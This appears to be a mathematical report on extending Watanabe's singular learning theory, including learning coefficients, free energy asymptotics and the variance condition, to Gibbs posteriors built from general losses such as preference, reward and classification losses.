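# Singular Learning Theory for Gibbs Posteriors with Losses That Are Not Log-Likelihoods

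## Gibbs posteriors, singular models and Watanabe's free energy formula

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies Bayesian learning in models where many parameter values produce the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example, since two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. Normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and matrix factorizations are other examples. Classical large-sample theory does not apply to these models because it assumes a single best parameter with a bell-shaped posterior around it. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology has developed singular learning theory since the late 1990s, using tools from algebraic geometry.

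Watanabe stated his theorems for a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data. A Gibbs posterior is a distribution over parameters that doesn't require a probability model. It is formed by exponentiating the negative of any loss, multiplying by a prior and normalizing, so the loss can be based on classification errors, preference comparisons or rewards. How much of Watanabe's theory holds for a Gibbs posterior depends on which properties of the log-likelihood each theorem uses.

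### Losses, excess losses and the Gibbs posterior

Take a model whose parameter w is a list of d real numbers in a bounded, closed set W, and a loss ℓ(z, w) that scores w on a sample z, lower being better. A sample might be an image with its label, or a prompt with two answers and a person's choice between them. The n samples come independently from an unknown distribution. The population loss L(w) is the mean of ℓ(z, w) over that distribution, and the empirical loss L_n(w) is its average over the n samples. Let w₀ be a parameter that minimizes L; there may be many. Two differences matter more than the losses themselves:

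f(z, w) = ℓ(z, w) − ℓ(z, w₀)

K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀)

The loss difference f is the loss of w minus the loss of an optimal parameter on one sample. Its mean is the excess loss K(w), which is never negative and equals zero exactly at the optimal parameters. On individual samples f can have either sign, because a suboptimal parameter can have a smaller loss than an optimal one on some of them.

For a log-likelihood, ℓ(z, w) = −log p(z | w). Watanabe (2012) notes in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that L(w) is then the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's. The KL divergence is nonnegative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. If some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, the problem is realizable, and K(w) is a KL divergence. For a general loss, realizable means that the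 model contains the best possible prediction for every input.

Now fix a prior density φ(w) and a number β > 0, the inverse temperature. The Gibbs posterior has the density

Π_n(w) = φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)) dw.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, write ω for β and call it the learning rate. Their example losses include the 0–1 loss of a classifier, squared error, and the check loss of quantile regression. With the log loss and β = 1, the exponential becomes a product of probabilities, so the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

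The same distribution also solves an optimization problem. Among all distributions ρ over parameters, Π_n minimizes

(average of L_n under ρ) + (1/nβ) · KL(ρ ‖ φ).

Writing out the divergence from the prior and collecting the terms under one logarithm turns the whole expression into (1/nβ) · [KL(ρ ‖ Π_n) − log Z_n]. Only KL(ρ ‖ Π_n) depends on ρ, and it reaches its minimum of zero at ρ = Π_n, so the Gibbs posterior minimizes the expression. It therefore balances low empirical loss against closeness to the prior, with less weight on the prior as n grows.

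*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) argues that this exponential form is the only coherent way to update beliefs about a loss-minimizing parameter. An update is coherent if two observations lead to the same posterior whether one processes them together or in turn. The update coincides with Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log of a known density, but with any other loss the statistician must also choose how to scale the loss against the prior.

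Singular learning theory gets most of its information from the normalizing integral Z_n. The negative logarithm of this integral, F_n = −log Z_n, is called the free energy, a name borrowed from statistical physics. In the Bayesian case it is minus the log of the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. Restricting the integral to a region U of the parameter space gives the free energy of that region, F_n(U). The Gibbs posterior probability of U is exp(F_n(V) − F_n(U)) times that of another region V, so a region whose free energy is lower by 3 is about twenty times as probable.

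### Singular models and the volume of good parameters

A model is regular if its optimal parameter is one isolated point at which the Hessian of L, the matrix of second derivatives, is positive definite. Near such a point K looks like a bowl. Every other model is singular. This definition is Watanabe's, and it depends on both the model and the true distribution. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) instead calls a model regular if distinct parameters always give distinct distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The Hessian definition is the useful one here because it needs only a loss, not a probability model.

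What replaces the bowl in a singular model is a statement about volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set of parameters with K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0, provided K is an analytic function (one that equals its power series near each point). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, and it is always a positive rational number. A small λ means that a large share of the parameter space is nearly optimal.

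Two models with two parameters each show the difference. Both treat a number y as a prediction plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with a uniform prior on [−1, 1]². The true y is pure noise, so the best prediction is zero.

- The regular model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two independent inputs, each with mean zero and mean square 2. The excess loss is K = w₁² + w₂², and only w = (0, 0) is optimal.
- The singular model predicts w₁w₂x from one such input, like a neural network with a single linear hidden unit. Here K = w₁²w₂², and every point on either axis is optimal.

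In the regular model, the parameters with K < ε fill a disc of area πε in a square of area 4. This is a fraction πε/4, so λ = 1 and m = 1. In the singular model, the condition is |w₁w₂| < √ε. Integrating gives the fraction √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the two axes cross. At ε = 0.0001, the fractions are about 0.00008 for the regular model and 0.056 for the singular model, which is roughly 700 times larger.

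Lau and colleagues illustrate the volume law with an even flatter function, K = w₁²w₂⁴. The fraction of the same square where K < ε is 2ε^(1/4) − √ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

| ε | K = w₁² + w₂² | K = w₁²w₂² | K = w₁²w₂⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000079 | 0.056 | 0.19 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000079 | 0.0079 | 0.062 |

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret the exponent λ as roughly the number of additional bits needed to specify the parameter when an already small tolerance ε is halved. Each halving therefore requires about half a bit per parameter in a regular model and less in a singular one.

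Volume can also scale differently from place to place. The local learning coefficient (LLC) at a parameter is the volume-scaling exponent in a small neighbourhood of it, with K measured from the loss at that parameter. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the points (0, ½) and (½, 0) are both global minima, but the first has LLC 1/2, because only the factor w₁² vanishes there, and the second has LLC 1/4, because only w₂⁴ vanishes there. The global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima, because the regions with the smallest exponent dominate the volume as ε shrinks.

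### Watanabe's formula

The central theorem turns this volume law into a statement about learning from data. For a log-likelihood and β = 1,

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1),

where O_P(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Watanabe first proved the formula for the average free energy in realizable singular models, in 2001. He extended it to the random F_n in 2009, and in 2010 to unrealizable cases that satisfy a further condition on the variance of f.

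A rough argument explains the shape of the formula. If we subtract nL_n(w₀) from the free energy and ignore the randomness of the sample, we are left with minus the logarithm of the integral of φ(w) exp(−nK(w)). The exponential is close to one where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to zero where K(w) is far above it, so the integral is about V(1/n). Minus the logarithm of V(1/n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a constant. The actual proof must also control the sampling noise, and the choice of loss matters in that step.

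At n = 10,000, the integral in the regular two-parameter example is 0.0000785, which gives a free energy of 9.45. The integral in the singular two-parameter example is about 0.0495, which gives a free energy of 3.0. The formula without its remainder gives 9.21 for the regular model and 4.61 − 2.22 = 2.39 for the singular model. Neither the log log term nor the constant is negligible at this sample size.

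In a regular model with positive prior density at the optimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 if the prior is positive at an optimal parameter in the interior of W, because K rises no faster than quadratically from an interior minimum. It is often much smaller. For example, Watanabe analyzes a small neural network with three parameters a, b and c, for which K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Its λ is 3/4, half the BIC's coefficient of 3/2.

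Applied to a region of parameter space, the formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and volume. Suppose region A has an excess loss of 0.01 at its best point and an LLC of 1/2, while region B contains a perfect parameter and has an LLC of 1. Ignoring sampling noise and bounded terms, A has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n < ½ log n, which holds up to about 280 samples. Beyond that, B has the lower free energy. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, liken such switches between regions to phase transitions in physics. They report that earlier work has verified this behaviour for Bayesian learning in small models. For networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the link between these switches and the stages of training remains a conjecture.

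### Why fine-tuning raises the question

Developers of large language models first train a network to predict text and then refine it. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data after such refinement, lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning as the three main current methods. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the probability of demonstrated answers, so its loss is a log-likelihood and Watanabe's setting applies.

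DPO learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO loss in terms of an implicit reward for each answer. The reward is a constant times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under a fixed reference model, plus a term that does not depend on w. A logistic function turns the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other, and the loss is minus the log of the probability that the preferred answer wins.

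Such a loss no longer scores the text itself, but it may still score the person's choice. A loss is a negative conditional log-likelihood if it has the form −log p(outcome | input, w) and the probabilities of the possible outcomes sum to one for every w. In plain DPO, the obvious candidate for the outcome is the person's choice. Variants with margins, weights or other link functions need checking one by one.

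The usual reinforcement learning objective is further from a log-likelihood. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes it as expected reward minus a constant times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the reference policy, where a policy is the model's distribution over answers. Papers in this field usually use β for both this constant and the one in DPO. This report calls both the KL coefficient τ, because β already denotes the inverse temperature, which scales a loss inside a distribution over parameters, while τ weights a divergence between distributions over answers.

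Without the KL term, the objective is the expected return R(w), the average total reward of the policy with parameter w. Elliott and colleagues define the regret G(w) as the best attainable expected return minus R(w), and use an estimate of it in the exponent of a Gibbs posterior. They justify this by a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to exp(−cost), although exp(−G(w)) is not the probability of any observed outcome. Because reinforcement learning in practice follows gradients rather than sampling from a posterior, they treat the posterior as an idealization of training, to be tested against real runs.

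Opinions differ on how much of the theory must be proved again for such losses. Wang and Yang write that Watanabe's analytic framework extends to general losses. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) instead stresses that, because the loss and learning rate can be chosen freely, someone has to prove that the posterior behaves well. Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different parts of the theory. The coefficient λ depends only on K and the prior, and one can compute it for any analytic excess loss. The free energy depends on the random function L_n, and K alone does not determine how L_n fluctuates.

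### Four jobs of the log-likelihood

In Watanabe's theory the log-likelihood does four jobs, and they are separable: a loss can fail at one and still manage another.

With a log-likelihood loss, the excess loss is a KL divergence, at least in the realizable case. Since that divergence is zero only when two distributions agree, all optimal parameters then define the same distribution, and f(z, w) = 0 at each of them for almost every sample z. In general, the excess loss is a difference of two average losses, which can be zero even when the losses differ on individual samples. For example, two classifiers can each err on a tenth of all inputs, and so have equal population loss, while erring on entirely different inputs.

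Watanabe's free energy formula requires the random fluctuations in nL_n(w) to be controlled near the optimum. A realizable log-likelihood guarantees this because the mean of f² is at most a constant times K(w), a condition Watanabe calls relatively finite variance.

The log-likelihood also gives a predictive distribution. Averaging p(z | w) over the posterior gives a probability for the next sample, and the log loss of that prediction is exactly F_{n+1} − F_n. Because log(n + 1) − log n is close to 1/n, we expect an average prediction loss of L(w₀) + λ/n, which Watanabe (2022) derives in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. The average prediction loss on the training samples is L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, is half the limiting value of n times the posterior variance of the loss on a single sample. A reward gives no density to average,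 so prediction error can't be derived from free energy in the same way without further assumptions.

Finally, the log-likelihood singles out β = 1. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) states that ordinary Bayesian inference results when the loss is −log p and the learning rate is 1. That loss cannot be rescaled, because probabilities must sum to one. Rewards have no natural unit, so they can be recorded in cents instead of dollars without changing the optimal policies. Doing so multiplies the regret by 100, which changes the Gibbs posterior exactly as multiplying β by 100 would.

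## The learning coefficient of an arbitrary loss

Without sampling noise, and with the minimum loss subtracted, the normalizing integral of the Gibbs posterior is

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nβK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The rough argument given earlier put this integral close to the prior volume V(1/n). An exact relation holds for every K ≥ 0, whether K is a KL divergence, an excess classification error or a regret:

Z(n) = ∫₀^∞ nβ exp(−nβt) V(t) dt,

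because exp(−nβK) is the integral of nβ exp(−nβt) over all t above K. So Z(n) is an average of V(t) over values of t around 1/(nβ). Putting the volume law V(t) ≈ c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1) under the integral gives

Z(n) ≈ c Γ(λ+1) (nβ)^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

where Γ is the gamma function. A fixed β adds only the constant λ log β to −log Z(n).

An analytic excess loss obeys a volume law under suitable conditions on the parameter set and prior. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves an expansion in powers of n and log n for the integral of exp(−n|f(w)|) against a prior, where f is any analytic function that vanishes somewhere on a compact set. The set must be defined by analytic inequalities, and the prior density must be an analytic function times a smooth positive one. An analytic excess loss satisfies the conditions on f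 because it is zero at w₀, and none of the hypotheses involves a probability model. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, place very similar conditions on the parameter set and prior when they restate Watanabe's theorem. They also require the prior to give positive probability to the parameters with 0 < K(w) ≤ ε for every ε > 0, since otherwise λ is undefined.

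Boundedness matters because, in an infinite quarter-plane, the region where 0 < ab < t has infinite area for every t. Smoothness cannot replace analyticity. The function K(w) = exp(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0, has derivatives of every order, but under a uniform prior on [−1, 1] the fraction of parameters with K < ε is 1/√(log 1/ε), which is still 27% at ε = 0.000001. This fraction shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so −log Z(n) grows like ½ log log n instead of λ log n.

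The shape of the parameter set can also change λ. In Lin's example, the function xy² has coefficient 2/3 near the origin on the triangle 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ ε, and 1/2 on the triangle 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ ε. The coefficients differ because only the second triangle has an edge along y = 0, where the function vanishes to second order.

### Reading λ from a monomial

Computing a volume directly is rarely practical, so the theory uses an equivalent definition. For a complex number z with positive real part, let

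ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

This is the zeta function of K. When z is negative, K^z blows up at the optimal parameters, and the integral diverges sooner if more of the prior lies near them. Under the volume law, the leading part of ζ(z) near t = 0 is proportional to

∫₀¹ t^(z+λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) dt = (m−1)! / (z+λ)^m.

The right-hand side extends ζ beyond the values of z for which the integral converges, and it becomes infinite at z = −λ. Mathematicians call such a point a pole, here of order m. Thus −λ is the largest pole of ζ and m is its order. (Lin writes K^(−z), which makes the poles positive.)

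For the monomial K = w₁²w₂² on the unit square with a uniform prior, ζ(z) = 1/(2z+1)², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the same values found earlier from areas. More generally, if K = u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d) and the prior density is a positive function times u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d), then coordinate u_j contributes a factor 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1), which has a pole at −(h_j+1)/(2k_j).

Most excess losses are not monomials. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities says that any analytic function becomes one after a suitable change of coordinates. Near each zero of K, finitely many overlapping patches w = g(u) cover the parameter space. In each patch K(g(u)) is a monomial times a factor that never vanishes, and so is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which g stretches volume. Therefore

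λ = min (h_j+1)/(2k_j),

where the minimum runs over all patches and all coordinates with k_j > 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that attain the minimum in a single patch.

*Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2018) applies this step to L(w) − L(w₀) without assuming that the model can reproduce the true distribution. One of its examples is a Gaussian model that cannot reproduce the true distribution and has K = a⁴/2, so λ = 1/4. Whether the posterior then behaves as expected from λ depends on the sampling noise. Watanabe also points out that a function has infinitely many resolutions, which all give the same λ because the zeta function is defined without g.

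For example, substituting a = b²s turns the sum K = a² + b⁴ into b⁴(1 + s²), and the factor 1 + s² never vanishes. The substitution multiplies areas by b², so h = 2 and 2k = 4 for the coordinate b, which gives (2+1)/4 = 3/4. The other patches give 3/4 or 1, so λ = 3/4.

Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, finds this shape in an equal mixture of two binomial distributions with two trials each and success probabilities ½ + θ₁ − θ₂ and ½ + θ₂. When both true probabilities are ½, K begins θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴, and the remaining terms are too small to affect λ. Under an independence condition on the leading terms, Kurumadani's general formula for such models is λ = ½(r + (d−r)/q), where r directions affect the log-likelihood at first order and the other d − r affect it only from order q onwards. Each of these flatter directions therefore adds 1/q as much to λ as a first-order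 direction does.

### Two rules for comparing losses

A new loss seldom needs a new resolution. Often it is enough to compare it with a loss whose coefficient someone has already computed.

**Comparison rule.** Suppose that c₁K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ c₂K₁ near the optimal parameters, for positive constants c₁ and c₂. Then K₁ and K₂ have the same λ and m. For the proof, note that K₁ < ε/c₂ implies K₂ < ε, which in turn implies K₁ < ε/c₁. Hence

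V₁(ε/c₂) ≤ V₂(ε) ≤ V₁(ε/c₁).

Dividing ε by a constant changes ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) by at most a bounded factor, so both volumes follow the same law. Parameters far from the optimum (K ≥ δ) are negligible because they contribute at most exp(−nβδ) to Z(n).

**Power rule.** Replacing K with K^p, where p > 0, divides λ by p and leaves m unchanged. The condition K^p < ε is the same as K < ε^(1/p), so the new volume is V(ε^(1/p)), which is proportional to ε^(λ/p) (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

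Lin uses the comparison rule to make log-likelihoods easier to handle. If a model of finitely many outcomes can reproduce the true probabilities q_i, and these are all positive, then the KL divergence near the optimum lies between two multiples of Σ(p_i(w) − q_i)². Unlike the divergence, this sum is often a polynomial, which algebraic software can process. The sum is also the excess loss of the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. So the log loss and the Brier score have the same λ, even though the Brier score is bounded and is not a log-likelihood.

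Lin's doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (2011), contains a more general statement for losses that depend on the parameters only through finitely many model outputs. If the population loss, as a function of those outputs, is analytic with a positive definite Hessian at its minimum, then the same change of coordinates resolves K for every such loss. The learning coefficient is that of the squared distance between the model's outputs and the best ones.

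When outputs depend on an input x, the same comparison works at each input. For example, if a classifier's scores are bounded, its expected excess logistic loss at each input lies between two fixed multiples of the squared error in the score. So if the network can produce the best score for every input, training it on noisy labels with the logistic loss gives the same λ as regression on the best scores.

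### The data, and the bound of half the parameter count

Even for a single loss, λ depends on the true function as well as the architecture. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers a network with weights a and b that computes ba^r x^r, where r ≥ 2, and observes its output function in Gaussian noise. If the true function is zero, K is proportional to b²a^(2r) and λ = 1/(2r). If it is any other function that the network computes at an interior parameter, λ = 1/2. With r = 2, changing the true function from zero to one of these others therefore doubles λ from 1/4 to 1/2, although the network, the loss and the prior stay the same.

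The bound λ ≤ d/2 also depends on the loss. Kurumadani, following Watanabe, states it for realizable likelihoods, but it holds whenever K(w) ≤ C|w − w₀|² near an interior optimum w₀ and the prior density stays above a positive constant there. The region where K < ε then contains a ball around w₀ with radius √(ε/C) and volume proportional to ε^(d/2).

An analytic K always meets this condition, but an excess loss with a kink may not. If K grows no faster than |w − w₀|^q, the same argument gives only λ ≤ d/q. For example, if a model predicts wx, the target is exactly zero, and the loss is absolute error, then K is proportional to |w|. The model has one parameter, so d/2 = 1/2, but λ = 1.

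A tighter bound holds for squared differences. Graziani quotes Lin's result that λ ≤ (d+r)/4, where r is the rank of the matrix of first derivatives of the model's outputs at an interior optimal parameter. The r directions that change the outputs to first order contribute ½ each, and the others contribute at most ¼ each, because K grows no faster than the fourth power of distance along them.

### Absolute error with and without noise

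The model that predicts abx shows how much the data can matter once the loss has a kink. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let y = 0, and give (a, b) a uniform prior on [−1, 1]². The absolute error |y − abx| is then |ab| for every sample, so K = |ab|. Lin's theorem applies directly because |ab| is the absolute value of an analytic function. The fraction of the square with |ab| < ε is ε(1 + log 1/ε), so λ = 1 and m = 2. The power rule gives the same answer, since |ab| is the square root of a²b², for which λ = 1/2.

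Now let y be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent of x. The best prediction is still zero, but a small wrong prediction δ now costs much less than |δ|. It moves closer to the samples on one side of zero and further from those on the other, and these effects cancel to first order. The second derivative of the expected absolute error with respect to δ is twice the noise density at δ. Near the optimum, therefore,

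K ≈ a²b² / (σ√(2π)).

The comparison rule gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so adding noise to the targets has halved the learning coefficient. At n = 10,000 with β = 1, the integral Z(n) is about 0.00098 without noise and 0.072 with noise of standard deviation 1. The free energy therefore falls from 6.9 to 2.6.

Other noise distributions give other exponents. If the noise has density |s| on [−1, 1], it rarely takes values near zero, and integrating twice gives K = |ab|³/3 and λ = 1/3.

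| Distribution of y | Loss | K near the optimum | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | Absolute error | \|ab\| | 1 | 2 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | Absolute error | 0.40 a²b² | 1/2 | 2 |
| Density \|s\| on [−1, 1] | Absolute error | \|ab\|³/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Any of these three | Squared error | a²b² | 1/2 | 2 |

Squared error gives the same K in every case, because the noise adds the same amount to every parameter's loss. With absolute error, λ depends on the noise distribution near its median.

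The exponent observed at finite n may differ from the limiting one. With σ = 0.001, K is close to |ab| wherever |ab| is well above 0.001, and it becomes quadratic in ab only below that. The integral therefore behaves as if λ were 1 when n is well under 1,000, and it shows the limiting exponent of 1/2 only when n is far above 1,000.

### Losses with kinks, jumps and flat regions

Wang and Yang define λ through the zeta function of the excess risk of a general loss, and they cite a classical result that the zeta function's poles are negative rational numbers. That result requires the excess risk to be analytic, or close to it. The 0–1 loss and the check loss are not analytic in the parameters, so the result applies to them only if averaging over the data makes the excess risk smooth enough to meet this requirement.

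Averaging over the data smooths a kink in the loss when the kink's location in parameter space varies continuously with the data. Gaussian noise in y has this effect for absolute error. Continuous inputs can have it for a ReLU unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the unit computes max(0, x − w), the true w is 0, x is uniform on [−1, 1] and the loss is squared error. For each positive x, the loss has a kink at w = x. The average is K = w²/2 − w³/3 for w > 0 and w²/2 − w³/6 for w < 0. This function has two continuous derivatives, but its third derivative jumps at zero, so it is not analytic. The comparison rule still gives λ = 1/2, because K lies between two multiples of w².

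Label noise does not smooth out the kinks in the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yw), where the label y is +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise. The kink is always at w = 1 when y = +1 and at w = −1 when y = −1, so the expected loss still has a sharp corner at its minimum, w = 1. As a result, λ = 1 instead of 1/2.

The 0–1 loss on a single input jumps as the parameter w varies, but its average over inputs can be continuous with a kink. Suppose x is uniform on [−1, 1], the true threshold is 0, and a classifier predicts the sign of x − w. It misclassifies a fraction |w|/2 of inputs, so λ is again 1. Flipping a fixed share of the labels, below one half, shrinks K by a constant factor and does not change λ.

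ReLU networks have a volume law even without smoothing if only finitely many inputs can occur, as with texts of bounded length over a fixed vocabulary. On each input, every unit is either on or off. The weights that produce a given pattern of on and off units form a region with polynomial boundaries, and within it the network's outputs are polynomials in the weights. If the loss is an analytic function of the outputs, K is analytic on each region, and Lin's theorem applies to each region separately. Z(n) is then a finite sum over the regions, and the slowest-decaying term determines λ and m.

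The one exception is a K that is zero on a set of positive volume. An analytic K on a connected parameter set has this property only if it is zero everywhere, but a non-analytic K can have it without being zero everywhere. For example, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − w), with w uniform on [0, 3] and every label positive, is zero for all w ≥ 1. Two thirds of the parameters are optimal, so Z(n) tends to 2/3 and the free energy has no log n penalty. One can write this as λ = 0. A ReLU unit that is off for every input has the same effect when the correct output is zero.

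Clipping large losses to a cap does not change λ in a noiseless realizable problem if the loss is continuous in w, uniformly over the data, because every sample's loss is below the cap near the optimum. With squared error and Gaussian noise, the cap reduces the curvature of the expected loss at the best prediction but leaves it positive, so λ is again unchanged. Raising all small losses to a common floor, however, can make every parameter in a neighbourhood of the optimum equally good, which reduces λ to zero.

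For a K that none of these arguments covers, one can still ask how fast the volume shrinks. Troiani and Murfet recall a formula of Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago that expresses λ as the limit of log V(ε)/log ε as ε goes to zero. The ratio does not require K to be analytic, so one can define λ as this limit where it exists, but λ can then lose familiar properties. It need not be rational, since K = |w|^√2 has λ = 1/√2. The power of the logarithm in the volume need not be a whole number either. For example, K = w² log(1/|w|) gives a volume proportional to √(ε / log(1/ε)). The limit does not exist for a K that alternates between |w| and w² over ever longer ranges of scale.

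The comparison and power rules still hold because they use only volumes, but the resolution of singularities may not apply. Watanabe's proof of the free energy formula uses it to compute λ and also to divide the loss difference f by the square root of K in the resolved coordinates. The result is an analytic random function whose fluctuations he can control. The division also requires a bound on the variance of f.

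## The variance condition that the free energy formula needs

The bound that Watanabe's division requires is the variance condition. It says that for some constant c,

E[f(z, w)²] ≤ c · K(w)

for every parameter w with K(w) small enough. Since K(w) is the mean of f(z, w), the condition rules out parameters that are almost optimal on average but do much better than w₀ on some samples and much worse on others.

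Let K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀), the average of f over the n samples. The total nK_n(w) has mean nK(w) and a standard deviation of at most √(c·nK(w)). If c = 2 and nK(w) = 100, for example, the total loss at w exceeds that at w₀ by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of at most about 14. The standard deviation can be comparable to the mean only where nK(w) is of order one or smaller.

The free energy equals nβL_n(w₀) − log I_n, where

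I_n = ∫ exp(−nβK_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The formula holds if I_n is n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) times a random factor of order one.

### The proof in five steps

For any fixed δ > 0, parameters with K(w) ≥ δ remain negligible even with sampling noise. Watanabe shows that nK_n(w) differs from nK(w) by at most a random multiple of √n, uniformly over W, so these parameters add at most about exp(−nβδ/2) to I_n. The five steps deal with the parameters near the optimum.

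The running example is the singular model from before, which predicts w₁w₂x. The noise ε is Gaussian with variance 1, x² has mean 2, the best prediction is zero, and β = 1. Then f = ½w₁²w₂²x² − w₁w₂xε.

1. Resolve K. In the resolved coordinates w = g(u), K(g(u)) is the monomial u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), written u^(2k) for short. This step needs only an analytic K. In the example K = w₁²w₂² is already a monomial, so u = w and u^k = w₁w₂.

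2. Divide f by u^k. The variance condition now reads E[f²] ≤ c·u^(2k). Expand f in powers of u₁. If a power lower than k₁ occurred, E[f²] would shrink more slowly than u₁^(2k₁) as u₁ goes to zero, which contradicts the condition. So u₁^(k₁) divides f, and the same argument works for the other coordinates. The result is f(z, g(u)) = a(z, u)·u^k with a function a that is analytic in u and has mean u^k. In the example, a = ½w₁w₂x² − xε.

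3. Apply a central limit theorem for functions. Let ξ_n(u) be the sum of u^k − a(z_i, u) over the samples, divided by √n. It has mean zero at every u. As n grows, the random function ξ_n converges in distribution to a Gaussian process ξ, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. In the example, ξ_n on the two axes is the sum of the x_iε_i divided by √n. It tends to a normal variable with variance 2, the same one at every optimal parameter.

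4. Add up f over the samples. By the definition of ξ_n,

   nK_n(g(u)) = n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξ_n(u).

5. Substitute t = n·u^(2k). The exponent −nβK_n becomes −βt + β√t·ξ_n(u), with the sign of the second term reversed where u^k is negative. The sample size now enters only through the prior probability of each range of t, which the volume law makes proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) t^(λ−1) dt. Therefore

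   I_n ≈ n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) · ∫∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−βt + β√t·ξ(u)) dt dμ(u),

   where μ is a measure on the optimal parameters in the resolved coordinates, with the sign of u^k absorbed into ξ. The double integral is random, positive and finite, so its logarithm is the O_P(1) term of the formula.

In the example, the last step gives I_n ≈ (log n / 4√n)·√π·exp(ξ²/4). Sampling noise lowers the free energy by about ξ²/4, which is one half on average, and does not change the coefficients of log n and log log n.

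Only step 2 uses a property that Watanabe derives from the likelihood. The other steps use the analyticity of f and the existence of its moments, which may or may not hold for a general loss. The limit in step 5 depends on the loss only through K and the covariances of f, so Watanabe notes that two problems with the same means and covariances of f have the same λ and singular fluctuation ν.

The third step is the most technically delicate. Watanabe assumes that f is analytic in w as a map into the functions of z with a finite s-th moment, where s is at least 6 or 8 depending on the paper. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) describes the convergence argument in Watanabe's 2018 textbook as heuristic and notes that the argument assumes f/u^k is differentiable at least d/2 + 1 times. A loss with kinks can fail such a requirement even when averaging makes K analytic. Absolute error with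 Gaussian noise is an example, because its slope jumps wherever the prediction crosses y.

The exponents themselves need less than a Gaussian limit. Suppose that |ξ_n(u)| ≤ M at every u. Since M√(nK) is at most (nK + M²)/2, step 4 puts nK_n between (nK − M²)/2 and (3nK + M²)/2. Consequently

exp(−βM²/2) · Z(3n/2) ≤ I_n ≤ exp(βM²/2) · Z(n/2),

where Z(n) is the noise-free integral of exp(−nβK). Replacing n by 3n/2 or n/2 changes log Z(n) by a bounded amount. So the formula follows whenever the largest value of |ξ_n| stays bounded in probability, whatever the limiting distribution.

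### Why a realizable likelihood satisfies the condition

Suppose that the loss is −log p(z | w) and that w₀ reproduces the true distribution. Then exp(−f) is the ratio p(z | w)/p(z | w₀). Its mean over the true distribution is the total probability under w, which is one. Adding exp(−f) − 1 inside the mean therefore changes nothing:

K(w) = E[f] = E[f + exp(−f) − 1].

The function t + e^(−t) − 1 is never negative and looks like t²/2 near zero. For |t| ≤ M, it is at least Bt², with B = (M + e^(−M) − 1)/M². If |f| never exceeds M, then E[f²] ≤ K(w)/B, which is the variance condition. The constant 1/B is 2.7 for M = 1 and approaches 2 as M shrinks. This agrees with Watanabe's result that a(z, u)² has mean exactly 2 at the optimal parameters of a realizable model.

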